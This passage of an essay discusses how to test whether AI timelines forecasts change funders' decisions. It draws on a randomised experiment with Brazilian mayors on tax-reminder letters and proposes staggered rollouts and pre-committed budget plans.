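The decisions in such a trial would be real but small. In a much larger experiment in Brazil, researchers randomised access to information and measured its effect on government policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a national association of municipalities that held a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited attended.

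Surveyors telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which had been invited. In the control group, 32% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, whether or not they attended, because mayors who choose to attend a talk about tax research may be keener on new tax policies anyway. They then scaled up the difference, which was only about 4 points, to allow for the invited mayors who stayed away. The resulting estimate for attendance is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points, even though the experiment involved over 1,800 governments.

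In a separate experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to give up, on average, lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. Most moved their beliefs towards the result, but about a quarter did not change them.

Two features of the mayors' experiment would be hard to reproduce with AI forecasts. Earlier trials had shown that reminder letters work. In Peru, for example, simple letters raised tax compliance by 10%. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident that adopting the letters was an improvement, although they couldn't observe whether more people paid their taxes as a result. Nobody has comparable evidence about which AI safety grants work. The experiment also needed hundreds of governments that faced the same choice, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. A forecasting group might find enough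 participants among universities, hospitals or local governments that are deciding how to protect themselves against AI-enabled cyberattacks. It could brief a random half of them and check a year later what they had bought or changed.

Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a direct recommendation to send the letters might have worked just as well without any research behind it. They could not rule this out because they had no control group that received an equally professional session without the findings. An AI forecasting trial that gave its control group an uninformative document could at least test whether the forecast's content mattered.

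### Choices that a funder makes only once

A larger sample won't help with the largest decisions. Coefficient Giving sets its total AI budget for a given year once, and 80,000 Hours can drop its other causes only once. If such an organisation were randomly assigned to see a forecast or not, there would be no second organisation to compare it with, and funders differ in ways that make a substitute hard to find. Splitting its staff into two teams wouldn't help much either, because staff would talk across teams and have usually read the published forecasts already.

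When there are only a few teams, giving them a model at different times can provide stronger evidence of its effect than splitting them into two groups. Suppose a funder commissions a new timelines model and gives it to six grant programmes, one a month, in random order. If each programme changes its grants soon after receiving the model, the order of the changes will match the order of release. If the model had no effect, the two orders would match exactly only once in 720 times. If the funder instead gave the model to only three of the six programmes, those three would all change more than the other three once in 20 times by chance alone.

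The method works only if programmes respond within weeks and don't pass the model on early. A striking new AI system in the third month could also disrupt it, because all the remaining programmes might change at once, whether or not they had the model. The funder would see this in the data but would have lost half of its comparisons.

When only one group of people can make a decision, the best option is for them to write down what they would do for several possible model outputs before seeing the real one. A funder with the diminishing returns described earlier might write that it would give short-timelines projects 31% of its budget if the probability of transformative AI by 2030 were 20%, 48% if it were 35%, and 64% if it were 50%. This shows how much the decision depends on the forecast without requiring a second funder. The Future Fund's thresholds were a step towards such a plan, but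 it never published the corresponding budgets.

To make the plan more credible, a third party could give the board three complete reports with different forecasts, only one of them real, and ask for a budget based on each. The board would learn which was real only after committing to all three budgets. This would give outsiders a dated statement of what the funder would have done with a different forecast, though it wouldn't show that the real one was right.

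Coefficient Giving could write such a plan for the updated timelines analysis that Muehlhauser mentioned, if the people who set the budget haven't already seen the result. Other funders could write one before they commission a model, to check whether any plausible output would change their budget.
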